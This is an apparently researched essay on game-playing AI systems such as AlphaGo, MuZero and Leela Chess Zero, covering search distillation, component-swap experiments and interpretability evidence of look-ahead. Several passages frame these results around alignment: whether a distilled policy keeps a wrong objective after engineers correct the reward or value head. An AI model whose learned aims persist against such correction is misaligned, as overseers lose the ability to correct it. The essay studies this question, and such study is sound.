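AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in 2015, had a policy network trained in two stages (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). The network first learned to predict strong human players' moves from about 30 million positions. It then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The retrained policy won more than 80% of its games against the human-imitating one, a gap of about 240 Elo.

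Without search, the retrained policy also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. Earlier networks from other groups, trained only on human moves, had won 11%. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the rise from 11% to 85%. In a separate tournament, AlphaGo's human-imitating policy won 55% of its games against Pachi, even though Pachi ran 400,000 simulations per move.

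AlphaGo Zero's policy learned by distillation, with the search's output as its target rather than the game's result. Silver and colleagues entered the raw network in a tournament, where it always played the move it gave the highest probability. It was rated 3,055 Elo, against 5,185 for the full program with five seconds of search per move. By the Elo formula, a 2,130-point gap means the raw network would win about one game in 210,000.

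The raw network was still strong, rated only 89 points below the AlphaGo version that used 176 graphics processors for search and beat the professional Fan Hui. The 2016 paper rated Fan Hui at 2,908. If the two papers' scales line up, as AlphaGo's nearly identical ratings in both suggest, the raw network would beat him more often than not.

*Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2019) takes the gap of about 2,000 Elo between the policy alone and the full program as a hint that training better policy networks can't easily replace search. Older figures fit this reading. AlphaGo's human-imitating policy was rated 1,517 alone, and the single-machine program with search was rated 2,890. AlphaGo Zero's policy was about 1,500 points stronger than AlphaGo's, yet the gap between policy and full program grew from about 1,400 points to about 2,100. A policy that plays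 much worse without search may still have the same aims as the full program.

### Chess

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's training method (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings for Leela's networks without search. An older convolutional network reaches 2,096 ± 40 when it plays from its policy head. A newer transformer, which processes the board's 64 squares as separate inputs, reaches 2,374 ± 37.

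Both networks play better when they choose by value, at 2,168 ± 36 and 2,466 ± 36 Elo. This method takes about 20 times as much computation per move, which is consistent with evaluating the position after every legal move and playing the move that leads to the best one. Policy-only strength therefore doesn't reflect everything the network has learned, since the value head can identify good positions that the policy head fails to steer into. Comparing positions one move ahead adds about 70 to 90 Elo. But when Hamrick and colleagues had MuZero choose by value with a search that ignored the prior, its scores collapsed. Correcting the value head would immediately affect the play of an agent that chooses by value, but not that of an agent that plays from its policy head.

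None of these ratings translates directly into a human title. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) gives the example of another searchless chess network, trained on evaluations by the chess program Stockfish. It is rated 2,895 from blitz games against people on the website Lichess but 2,299 from a tournament against chess engines. The Elo formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 600 points to everyone in a pool would change none of its predictions. Online ratings also tend to be well above over-the-board ratings, and people in blitz games make mistakes under time pressure that engines don't. Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master" to "grandmaster" for these networks, because nobody has tested them at classical time controls.

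Forced checkmates show more directly where a policy needs search. Miłosz and colleagues tested Leela's transformer on positions with a forced mate in one to five moves, always playing the policy head's top move. It solved 99.9% of the mates in one, 77% of the mates in four and 58% of the mates in five. The greater number of moves can't by itself explain the drop, because a player who got 99.9% of single moves right would solve more than 99% of five-move puzzles. The policy becomes less reliable when the win depends on a long exact sequence.

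### Search in training and search at test time

Go and chess reward exact calculation, so results from them may exaggerate how much a policy loses without search. Hamrick and colleagues studied MuZero on a wider range of eight tasks. Five were 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Hero, and Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pac-Man with randomly generated mazes. The other three were physics simulations in which MuZero had to swing a double pendulum upright (Acrobot), make a cheetah run or make a humanoid stand.

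The versions of MuZero being compared differ in whether they use search to compute training targets, to choose actions during training or to choose actions at test time. Scores are scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

The simplest version, One-Step, looked only one step ahead to compute its targets and always acted by sampling from its policy. Its median score across the tasks was 46.7. Using full tree search only to compute the targets raised the median to 68.5, and using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7. A version that did both, but still acted from the policy at test time, reached 90.3. Adding search at test time raised the median to 100.

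| Task | Search for both targets and acting in training, none at test time | Search for targets only | Search for acting in training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 100.3 | 91.9 | 109.4 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 67.6 | 104.9 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 92.5 | 46.0 | 57.7 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | 48.8 | 34.5 |
| Acrobot | 32.6 | −0.1 | 27.7 |

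When search was used only in training, the policy alone scored at least 87% of the full agent's result on six of the eight tasks, all but Go and Acrobot. Without search at test time, the Go agent's win rate against Pachi fell from 72% to 40%, and the Acrobot score fell from 620 to 203. Some of this loss may have occurred because the agents sampled actions from the policy instead of taking the most probable one, which hurts performance whenever the policy spreads its probability widely. Miłosz and colleagues found that when Leela's transformer sampled its moves, sharpening the distribution according to how settled the game looked added 361 Elo.

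Training a good policy doesn't require deep search. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps during training, the policy still performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. In Ms. Pac-Man, two simulations per search were enough to learn well. Searching longer at test time doesn't reliably improve performance much either. In the seven tasks other than Go, trained agents scored a median of 4.7 points lower with 625 simulations, the most in this test, than with their usual number, possibly because errors in the learned model compound over longer plans.

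Search also did little to help a policy in unfamiliar environments. Minipacman agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes then played new ones as a test. Planning with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. Planning with an exact simulator helped more, but scores levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved.

Agents that acted from these policies without search would keep earning their old rewards at nearly the same rate on most of the tasks, even if an engineer had replaced the reward and value heads. This would be true whether the policies hold preferences or only habits.

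### What distillation copies

A policy can reach the same outcomes as the search without having the search's objective, because distillation trains it only on the share of search visits each move received, not on the values the search compared, the lines it examined or the rule for who wins.

Suppose one search optimises for winning, and another for winning within 300 moves, with longer games counted as losses. If neither search examines any line that comes near that length, both will choose the same moves and produce the same training data, so distillation would give both agents the same policy. The searches would behave differently in a very long game, but the training data doesn't show which one the policy should match there. The policy's behaviour would depend on how the network happens to generalise.

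Miłosz and colleagues identify two further mismatches between imitating a search and playing without one. One is that the visit distribution is only a noisy guide to the best move for a player who won't search. In the two-move example from the previous section, the worse move still receives 21% of the visits after 800 simulations, so a perfect copy of the search would give it 21% too. Leela's policy shows a similar spread in a rook-and-knight endgame from their tests, where only one of 24 legal moves gives mate. It puts 68.7% on the mate and 26.6% on a check that doesn't mate. Playing the policy's top move finds the mate here, but sampling from the policy would miss it nearly a third of the time.

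Without search, the policy is a weaker player and also gets into different positions from those in its training games, which come from players who search. A policy that agreed with its search on 99% of moves would still choose a different move at least once in about a third of games with 40 moves a side. After that, it would be playing from a position that the search might never have reached, where its training is less likely to apply.

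### Amplification and distillation

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes AlphaGo Zero as repeating two steps. In the amplification step, tree search calls a fast but weak policy many times to reach a better decision than a single call would give. In the distillation step, training teaches the policy to produce that better decision directly, which makes the next search stronger. Christiano has asked when such a loop could preserve an agent's aims as the agent gets stronger.

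Christiano contrasts an amplification loop with ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs a reward function that captures what people want. The loop instead needs a way to improve a policy while preserving its alignment, meaning the match between its aims and those of its designers. If the first policy is close enough to aligned and every round preserves this, the final policy could be both powerful and aligned. Christiano hoped that letting a policy "think longer" might improve it while preserving alignment, though using tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not.

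One commenter on the essay explains this by saying that tree search maximises a given formula, and that optimising an imperfect formula strongly enough leads away from what its designers wanted. This objection concerns whether the formula matches the designers' aims, not whether the search preserves its objective. A search could pass its objective on accurately through every round, and the result would still be bad if the objective was wrong. An engineer who later corrected the reward would still have a policy that had thoroughly learned the wrong objective.

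Christiano also describes the loop as converging towards a fixed point, a policy that further search no longer changes. The formula for the ideal visit shares shows what this means under PUCT. A fixed point requires the shares to equal the prior:

$$P(a) = \frac{\lambda\,P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

For every move with a prior above zero, this gives *Q(a)* = α − λ, so the search must assign the same value to all the moves that the policy still plays. If two of these values differed, the search would give the better move a larger share than its prior, and distillation would raise its probability in the next round. At a fixed point, the policy is therefore consistent with the search's values for the moves it still plays, but it may miss a better move whose prior has fallen to zero.

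This agreement depends on the value estimates as much as on the policy. Christiano notes that, strictly, the weak agent in AlphaGo Zero is the policy and the value function together. Another commenter adds that every game of Go eventually has a winner, which keeps the policy from drifting away from reality completely. So in AlphaGo Zero the policy doesn't have to carry the goal from round to round alone, because each batch of results trains the value head on winning again. If the policy misrepresents the search's aim in some position, the next search there can correct it, as long as training visits that position.

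A policy that acts without search has no such correction, so the distillation step has to be faithful even in situations that training didn't cover. A commenter says that making this step safe is probably the hardest challenge for Christiano's approach, because arbitrary supervised learning doesn't guarantee safety. Possible remedies mentioned in the discussion are adversarial training, formal verification and tools for inspecting networks. AlphaGo Zero's training used none of these to check what its policy would do in unfamiliar positions.

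### Training the policy to win without search

If imitating search were as good as learning to win, training a search-imitating policy directly on winning should gain nothing. Miłosz and colleagues tested this with Leela's transformer, the network rated at 2,374. They had it play against itself without search for 2,000 training steps and adjusted the policy according to how much each move improved the expected result:

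$$A(s,a) = \big(1 - v(s')\big) - v(s)$$

Here *v* is the value head's estimate of the score for the player to move, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. After the move, the position is *s′* and it is the opponent's turn, so 1 − *v(s′)* is the estimate for the player who just moved. If a move raises that player's expected score from 0.50 to 0.60, *A* is 0.10 and the move becomes more probable. When a game ends, its true result replaces the estimate.

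Most versions also included a penalty for moving away from the original policy, usually KL(*P*₀, *P*), where *P*₀ is the original policy and *P* the new one. As in PUCT, this order of the KL divergence gives a large penalty when the new policy nearly rules out a move to which the original policy gave substantial probability. An alternative, the entropy bonus, rewards the policy for spreading its probability over all legal moves. Some runs also used an adaptive temperature, which makes the program sample less randomly once the value head's estimate indicates that the game is decided.

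| Further training | Accuracy on 100,000 puzzles | Elo relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.85% | 0 |
| Self-play, no penalty, fixed temperature | 94.04% | −0.5 ± 8.3 |
| Self-play, KL(*P*₀, *P*), fixed temperature | 94.72% | +16.6 ± 8.3 |
| Self-play, KL(*P*₀, *P*), adaptive temperature | 94.87% | +11.7 ± 8.3 |
| Self-play, entropy bonus, adaptive temperature | 94.90% | −5.8 ± 8.3 |
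| Puzzle solutions only | 96.80% | −258.0 ± 9.1 |

The largest gain in strength was 16.6 Elo, in a different run from the one where the same penalty raised puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9%. In a direct match of 1,000 games, the strongest version scored 52% against the original. This small gain may be an overestimate, because it is the best of many configurations. Reversing the KL divergence gave almost the same best result, +16.2 Elo.

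So imitating search seems to be a good substitute for learning to win, though 2,000 steps are too few to show how much better a policy could become. AlphaGo gained about 240 Elo when it switched from imitating people to learning to win, but that took 1.28 million whole games, while the chess experiment used only about 2 million single moves. Leela's value head also suggests that there is more to gain. The original network plays 92 Elo better when it chooses moves by value than when it uses its policy head, and the new training, which relied mostly on value estimates, closed less than a fifth of that gap.

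The network trained only on solutions to a large set of puzzles became much better at new puzzles but scored only about 22% in games against the original. Miłosz and colleagues attribute this to the choice of positions, since puzzles are specially selected and gave the network no practice in the ordinary positions that its own play leads to. Silver and colleagues had seen a similar split in Go, where a network trained on human games predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network but lost to it when both used search. Agreement with good moves, even winning ones, is therefore weak evidence that a policy will win whole games.

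A policy's strength without search is also a poor guide to its usefulness as a prior. When Silver and colleagues tried two policies in AlphaGo's search, the one trained to imitate humans worked better, although it was the weaker player without search. They suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while training on wins favours a single best move. Leela's transformer narrowed in the same way when it was trained on winning with no penalty, and one four-move opening sequence came to hold 99.9% of its probability. A search using that prior would explore very little else, so a policy that is only slightly better at winning without search could have a much stronger influence on a searching agent.

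## What happens when the prior or the value head is swapped or switched off?

Some experiments keep the search but replace or remove one of the components that guide it. A bad prior usually makes these agents much weaker, and in several games it does more damage than a bad value estimate. How much weaker the agent becomes depends on the game, on what replaces the original component, and on how reliable the other components are in situations that the original prior steered the agent away from.

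### Exchanging parts between checkpoints

The most direct swap experiment comes from Zheng and colleagues (2022). *Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity* studied AlphaZero-type agents that play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, covering 13 networks and 497 agents. The researchers exchanged policy functions or value functions between agents from early, middle and late in training. For example, a late agent could search with an early agent's policy and its own value function, or with its own policy and the early agent's value function.

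A barely trained policy hurt a trained agent more than a barely trained value function did. The one exception was that early agents gained more from a mid-training value function than from a mid-training policy. This may be because of how PUCT allocates simulations. An early policy spreads its probability fairly evenly, so every move gets about the same exploration bonus and differences in value determine where the simulations go. Better values therefore help immediately. A late policy concentrates the simulations on a few moves, so an agent that loses it has to spread the same number of simulations over many moves it used to ignore.

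Zheng and colleagues also estimated the contributions by regression across their agents, but a correlation of 0.94 between explanatory measures weakens that analysis. It makes the uncertainty about each measure's separate effect nearly three times what it would be if the measures were uncorrelated. The swaps are better evidence because they change only one component.

The agent still aims to win after either kind of swap. An AlphaZero-type search scores finished games by the rules, and on a board with only 36 squares it can often reach the end of the game. A late agent with a naive value function keeps this scoring and a policy distilled from searches that optimized for winning, while one with a naive policy keeps the scoring and a good value function. The experiment therefore measures how much each component adds to skill when the objective stays the same.

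### AlphaGo without its policy network

AlphaGo suits this kind of test because its policy and value networks were separate. It also evaluated positions with rollouts, in which a fast and fairly crude move-picker plays the game out to the end. Silver and colleagues (2016) switched off different combinations of these parts and entered the variants in a tournament with five seconds per move. The variants without the policy network took their priors from a much simpler model based on small patterns of stones and a few other features.

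| How the search evaluates positions | Elo with the policy network | Elo with the simple prior |
|---|---|---|
| Value network and rollouts | 2,890 | 2,077 |
| Rollouts only | 2,416 | 1,457 |
| Value network only | 2,177 | 1,655 |

Removing the policy network alone lowered playing strength by 813 points, and removing the value network alone lowered it by 474. The policy network added at least 500 points however the search evaluated positions. These figures understate what a prior contributes, because even the simple prior used without the network favours plausible moves over the rest of the board.

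The search with the simple prior, the value network and rollouts won only 52% of its games against the policy network playing alone (95% confidence interval 35% to 67%). Their ratings, 2,077 and 1,517, would predict a win rate of about 96%. In this pairing, five seconds of search with good evaluations and a poor prior was roughly as good as a good prior with no search.

A more accurate prior can also make the whole program weaker. Silver and colleagues tried a larger policy network that averaged its output over eight rotations and reflections of the board. When both networks played without search, it beat AlphaGo's usual policy network in 69% of games. When each supplied the prior for a full search, the larger network won only 5%. It took 55 milliseconds per position, compared with 5 for the usual network, which probably left time for far fewer simulations. A swap can therefore change a program's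 strength because of how long the new component takes to run, rather than because of the moves it recommends.

In Othello, by contrast, the value function mattered more than the policy function, according to the abstract of Kiminori Matsuzaki's *Empirical Analysis of PUCT Algorithm with Evaluation Functions of Different Quality* (2018), as reproduced on the Chess Programming Wiki. The paper tested PUCT with variants of a champion-level program's evaluation function. Othello positions typically offer around ten legal moves, against hundreds in Go, so a prior is less necessary for narrowing the search. A fair comparison is also hard to define because damage to a policy and damage to a value function have no common unit, so the ranking may depend on how bad a replacement the experimenter chooses for each.

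### MuZero with a uniform prior

In AlphaZero and AlphaGo, a search with a bad prior wastes simulations but still simulates the real game. MuZero searches inside a learned model, and He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found that removing the prior there causes a second problem. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout.

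He and colleagues tested all four combinations of two choices: the search used either MuZero's learned model or an exact copy of the environment, and either the learned prior or a uniform one that gave every action the same probability. To isolate the model's contribution, they also removed the value head and estimated each leaf by a rollout, a run of random actions inside the model. The planning horizon was 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout.

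With the uniform prior and the learned model, search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than with the exact model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Search in the learned model did better with the learned prior. Given enough simulations, it outperformed the policy playing alone by a limited amount in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. In Breakout, more simulations improved search, but it never outperformed the policy.

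If the prior only saved time, a longer search should make up for its absence. The gap between guided and unguided search closed as the number of simulations grew with the exact model, but with the learned model it did not close quickly, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander it was also larger, which suggests that the prior was doing more than saving time.

He and colleagues traced the difference to the model's errors. For a sequence of *h* actions, they compared the discounted reward that the model predicts with the reward that the environment pays:

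$$\text{error} = \left|\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_{t+k}\;\right|$$

Here *r* is the real reward at each step and *u* is the reward head's prediction. They computed this error for every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four actions in the other two tasks, then ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to carry them out. In all three tasks, the error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

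MuZero's training explains the pattern. The model learns from games that the agent has played, so it has little data on the results of actions that the agent rarely takes. He et al. also used models from one point in training to evaluate the agent's behaviour at other points, and each model was most accurate for behaviour from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the agent later learned, so a longer search in an early model might not have rated those policies as better.

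The learned prior favours the actions the agent usually takes, which are also the ones the model predicts best. He et al. tested this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. Searches guided by the learned prior stayed closer to it and simulated futures with smaller prediction errors than searches guided by the uniform prior.

This creates a dilemma for an engineer who wants MuZero to pursue a new objective. Keeping the old prior concentrates the search on the old behaviour, while removing it spreads the search into regions where the reward head and the rest of the model have had little training. Checking the reward head on ordinary games wouldn't reveal the problem, because those games consist mostly of actions whose rewards it predicts well. The agent needs new experience of the actions that the new objective favours, but the old prior makes it less likely to gather that experience.

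We can learn little about the value head from this test, because the agents searched without it. A rollout of random actions is a poor guide in a game like Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft that fires its engines at random usually crashes. A trained value head might have made the unguided search work, but an experiment on other MuZero agents gives reason to doubt it.

### Values without a prior

Hamrick and colleagues removed MuZero's prior but kept its value head. They replaced the usual tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth, in arbitrary order, before going deeper. After searching, the agent took the action with the highest value instead of the one with the most visits. They ran this search both with the learned model and with an exact simulator of the environment.

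Scores collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search. This happened even when the exact simulator replaced the learned model, so errors in that model can't be the main cause. The value head was then the only learned part the agent still relied on.

Sokoban is the clearest case because a position has only five possible actions. With five simulations, the breadth-first agent can try each action once and take the one with the highest value. It still did substantially worse than an agent playing directly from a MuZero policy, which solves about 85% of the puzzles. A shortage of simulations, the usual explanation when a search loses its prior, can't explain this result because the agent had already examined every option.

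Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value head is more often wrong about positions that follow unlikely actions. Suppose one of the five actions leads to a familiar position worth 0.9, and the value head gets it right. The other four lead to unfamiliar positions worth 0.7, and for each of these the value head is equally likely to be 0.4 too high or 0.4 too low. The agent goes wrong if even one of the four looks better than 0.9, and the probability of that is

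$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 \approx 94\%$$

The errors average zero, yet the agent nearly always picks a worse action, because choosing the highest estimated value favors actions whose values are overestimated. A prior that gave the four unfamiliar actions little probability would have kept a short search from trying most of them.

Besides lacking a prior, the breadth-first search differed from MuZero's search in how it passed values back up the tree. It took the maximum of the values it had seen instead of their average. Averaging dampens a single overestimate, whereas taking the maximum passes it all the way to the root, so this difference may explain part of the collapse. The comparison by He and colleagues isolates the effect of the prior better, because they changed the prior and kept the rest of the tree search the same.

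The ordinary search showed a milder version of the same problem. In Minipacman mazes that the agents hadn't trained on, scores with the exact simulator began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to errors in the value head and the policy, and say that the fall was less drastic than with breadth-first search because the prior kept the search closer to familiar play. They also note that a tree search with a fixed depth limit approaches the breadth-first answer as the number of simulations grows. A longer PUCT search weakens the prior's influence, which can make the agent worse if the search stops at a fixed depth where the value head is unreliable.

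The agent still failed even with perfect rewards from the exact simulator. An engineer who corrected the reward predictions would therefore also have to correct the value head on positions the agent has rarely seen, and tests on its normal play would include few of those positions.

### Prior and value from different networks

AlphaGo's search worked well with a policy network trained on human games and a value network that had learned to predict whether a different policy would win. This is one counterexample to the idea that the prior and the value head are tightly bound to each other, since a search that took them from different networks should then work badly.

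Lan and colleagues built a more deliberate mixture for NoGo, a variant of Go on a 9×9 board in which captures are illegal and a player with no legal move loses. Their program, Multiple Policy Value MCTS, uses a small network and a large one that costs eight times as much to run. Each grows its own tree. The small network's tree is usually bigger, and the large network spends its simulations on the positions that the small network has visited most. Where a position is in both trees, they share one value and one prior:

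$$V(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}V_{\text{small}}(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}V_{\text{large}}(s), \qquad P(s,a) = p_{\text{large}}(a \mid s)$$

At the most important positions, the prior comes entirely from the large network, while half of the value comes from the small one. In the first experiment, both networks had learned from the same 200,000 games. The combination was rated 527 Elo above an established NoGo program when it had a computing budget equal to 1,600 runs of the large network, split evenly between the two. At their best, the large network alone reached 472 and the small one alone 323. The combination also beat single networks of intermediate size. When the researchers instead trained the two networks separately by self-play, the combination beat both at all eight stages of training they compared.

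Lan and colleagues replaced the small network with an obviously worse "mini-net", and 800 simulations with the mini-net plus 100 with the large network did about as well as before. They infer that the combination benefits more from the extra lookahead than from the quality of the weaker network. The combination worked despite poor values from one network, as long as a better network supplied the prior and the other half of the value at the most visited positions.

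An engineer can therefore take the prior and the value from different networks and still have a strong player. But Lan and colleagues' networks both learned to win at NoGo, and AlphaGo used both of its networks to win at Go. In each case, the outputs are compatible partly because the networks had learned about the same game, with the same rule for who wins. None of these experiments combined one agent's prior with the values of an agent that had a different goal.

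Lan and colleagues also trained both networks on games played by the combined search, using the visit distribution from the small network's tree as the policy target for both. With the same training budget, the large network was 252 Elo stronger than the best network trained on its own searches, when each used 800 simulations per move in testing. The large network's policy head had therefore learned from searches that relied on another network's values. An engineer tracing the source of such a policy's preferences would have to examine that other network too.

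### What a component leaves behind in the weights

Switching a component off after training shows what the agent can do without it, but the rest of the network keeps what it learned from that component. In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured both the lasting effect of training with a prior and the immediate effect of using it by switching the prior on or off separately during training and testing.

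Li and colleagues derived their agents' prior partly from a hand-written module that spots urgent tactics. In Gomoku, a game of five-in-a-row, it finds moves such as blocking an opponent who is about to complete a line, and in Go it finds moves that rescue stones from immediate capture. In the strictest version, the module limits the search to these urgent moves whenever there are any. It acts only at the root, and the network never receives its output. After training, they tested how often the agents made a necessary defensive move, with 32 simulations per move. Switching the module off left the network's own prior and the search in place.

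| Game | Module used in training | Correct defence, module off in the test | Correct defence, module on in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | No | 13.8% | 100% |
| Gomoku | Yes | 26.3% | 100% |
| Go | No | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Go | Yes | 33.8% | 99.6% |

An ordinary ablation would compare the agent that never had the module with the agent that had it throughout. Writing *R* for the rate of correct defences, with the first subscript for training and the second for testing, that comparison splits into two parts:

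$$R_{\text{on,on}} - R_{\text{off,off}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{on,off}} - R_{\text{off,off}})}_{\text{learned}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{on,on}} - R_{\text{on,off}})}_{\text{supplied during the test}}$$

In Gomoku, the total difference is 86.2 percentage points, of which the network had learned about 12.6. The only way to find out how much the network has learned is to test the trained agent with its module off. Adding the module to the agent that had never trained with it, then subtracting the gain from the total, would wrongly suggest that the network had learned nothing, because that gain is also 86.2 points.

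The networks learned about as much from a gentler version of the module, which raised the prior of urgent moves without ruling out others. What they learned also carried over poorly to new kinds of defensive position, where guidance added only 1.3 points, compared with 17.3 on kinds that had come up in training.

Some of what an agent learns may be stored outside its policy head. In Go, the probability that the trained policy gave to tactical moves rose from 0.3% to 24%, so the policy had clearly learned to favour them. In Gomoku it rose only from 2.5% to 3.4%, although correct defences nearly doubled. Since the agents still searched during the test, some of the Gomoku gain may have come through the value head, which had been trained on games that the module influenced. The same could happen with any prior. If an engineer deletes a trained agent's policy head, its value head will still make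 forecasts based on games whose moves the deleted policy helped to choose.

### Lost strength and lost goals

The forum post *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer?* discusses what AlphaGo's ablation results imply about goals. Its author thinks of the value network as an estimate of expected utility and the policy network as an "adaptation executor", which reproduces familiar patterns without aiming at any result. The author is surprised that adding a pattern-matcher improves the results of a system that chooses by consequences.

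Several commenters say that the policy network directs the search. One adds that a type of move with a low average value is still worth examining if it occasionally wins outright. The author favours another explanation, that a search can run into flaws in the value network. In a lost position, for example, moves that make the value network overrate the position may score higher than moves that put up real resistance. Hamrick and colleagues' results with MuZero make this explanation plausible. On either account, the prior improves AlphaGo's play without adding a separate aim.

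The MuZero experiments also suggest that a score can't distinguish an agent that has stopped pursuing reward from one that is pursuing it with bad information. He and colleagues' unguided search favoured the actions with the highest predicted rewards, and their breadth-first agent took the action with the highest estimated value. Both agents followed their reward estimates with less interference from a prior than ordinary MuZero does, but they scored badly because those estimates were wrong for the actions they chose.

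One way to tell them apart would be to restore the agent's strength while leaving the prior out. A commenter on the post guesses that AlphaGo without its policy network, but with about 40 times as much computation for search, would play better than the original. Another doubts this and suggests trying the experiment with KataGo, an open-source Go program. If the extra search restored the old results, the prior would have been making the search more efficient, and the other components would be enough to sustain the goal.

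A swap could test for goals directly if the two donor agents had learned different goals. An experimenter could train one agent to win at four-in-a-row and another to lose, then run the first agent's search with the second agent's prior. Weaker play alone would be ambiguous. But if the agent kept setting up lines of four for its opponent in positions where even a short search with a uniform prior would avoid them, the prior would be the likeliest source of that behaviour.

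## Does the policy network pursue a goal or only repeat moves that once served one?

Swapping a prior into another agent can show how the prior changes that agent's play, but very different computations inside the policy network could produce the same change. Researchers have looked inside such networks and found that some compute consequences several moves ahead without tree search, so a policy can do more than repeat old moves. They have found much less about what the planning is for. Methods that infer goals from behaviour don't identify its purpose, because any policy is consistent with many goals.

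### Two pictures of a policy

A policy made only of habits would link familiar positions to the moves that past searches chose in them. The alternative is a network that predicts where moves lead and picks them for their consequences.

When the usual mate is blocked, as in the earlier example, only a network that plans should reliably find another route. Extra computing time should also help a network that plans, but not one that only repeats stored moves. A network that plans must also represent future moves somewhere, so altering that representation should change the move it makes now.

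As with searchless play, success or failure in unfamiliar positions isn't enough to show whether a network pursues a goal or repeats moves that once served one. A network could also do both, calculating in sharp positions and relying on patterns in quiet ones. So the best evidence comes from experiments on the networks' internal activations, the numbers they compute on the way to an output.

### Look-ahead inside Leela's policy network

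The main study of a distilled policy is *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024). They examined a 15-layer, 109-million-parameter transformer from Leela Chess Zero, which had learned from searches run by an earlier Leela model. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares and scores a move using only those for the squares where the move starts and lands. They guessed that information about future moves would also be stored in the activations for the squares those moves involve.

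They looked for positions that simple pattern recognition would get wrong. From 900,000 puzzles on the website Lichess, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much smaller Leela network did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of its consequences, it should represent something about h4 before White has moved.

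To test this, they used activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the winning move no longer worked. Then they reran the original puzzle, replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If this lowers the probability the network assigns to the winning move, the original activations on that square carried information the network needed. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but barely affected the small network, to isolate differences that simple patterns miss.

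Patching the square where the follow-up move lands (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by an average of 1.88, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the next move lands, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to take 50% to 37%.

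In the second experiment, Jenner and colleagues removed a single attention link. In this transformer, attention heads move information between squares, and each head gives every pair of squares a weight. One head in layer 12 often put a large weight on the link from the follow-up move's landing square to the next move's landing square. The researchers set that weight to zero, changing one of about 1.5 million attention weights. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

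Other heads have attention patterns that closely match the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the researchers blocked these heads from carrying information about what the piece could do after the follow-up move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece had little effect, which makes this some of the best evidence that the network uses the consequences of a future move.

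Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations. Given the next move, the probe identified the follow-up move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. The probe results show only that the information is present, but the patching and ablation results show that the network also uses it.

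These results come from positions chosen to reveal look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead everywhere. In 83% of their puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in the other 17%, where the single attention link mattered less than the head's other links combined.

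The look-ahead mechanisms are also in the shared trunk, so training on game results may have helped build them. An engineer who replaced only the value head would leave these mechanisms in place.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to longer lines. The network held information about moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves (the player's own fourth). The information about the seventh move was faint, since a probe did only slightly better than on a random network. The attention head in layer 12 responded to similar arrangements of landing squares whether they arose at the start of a line or later in it. A separate memorised rule for each depth would not easily explain that similarity.

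Cruz also tested whether the network weighs several lines. Of about 4 million puzzles, 609 met the requirements, mainly that Leela's probability was split between two first moves. Patching the square of one line's follow-up move often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as expected if each follow-up supports its own first move and the two lines compete.

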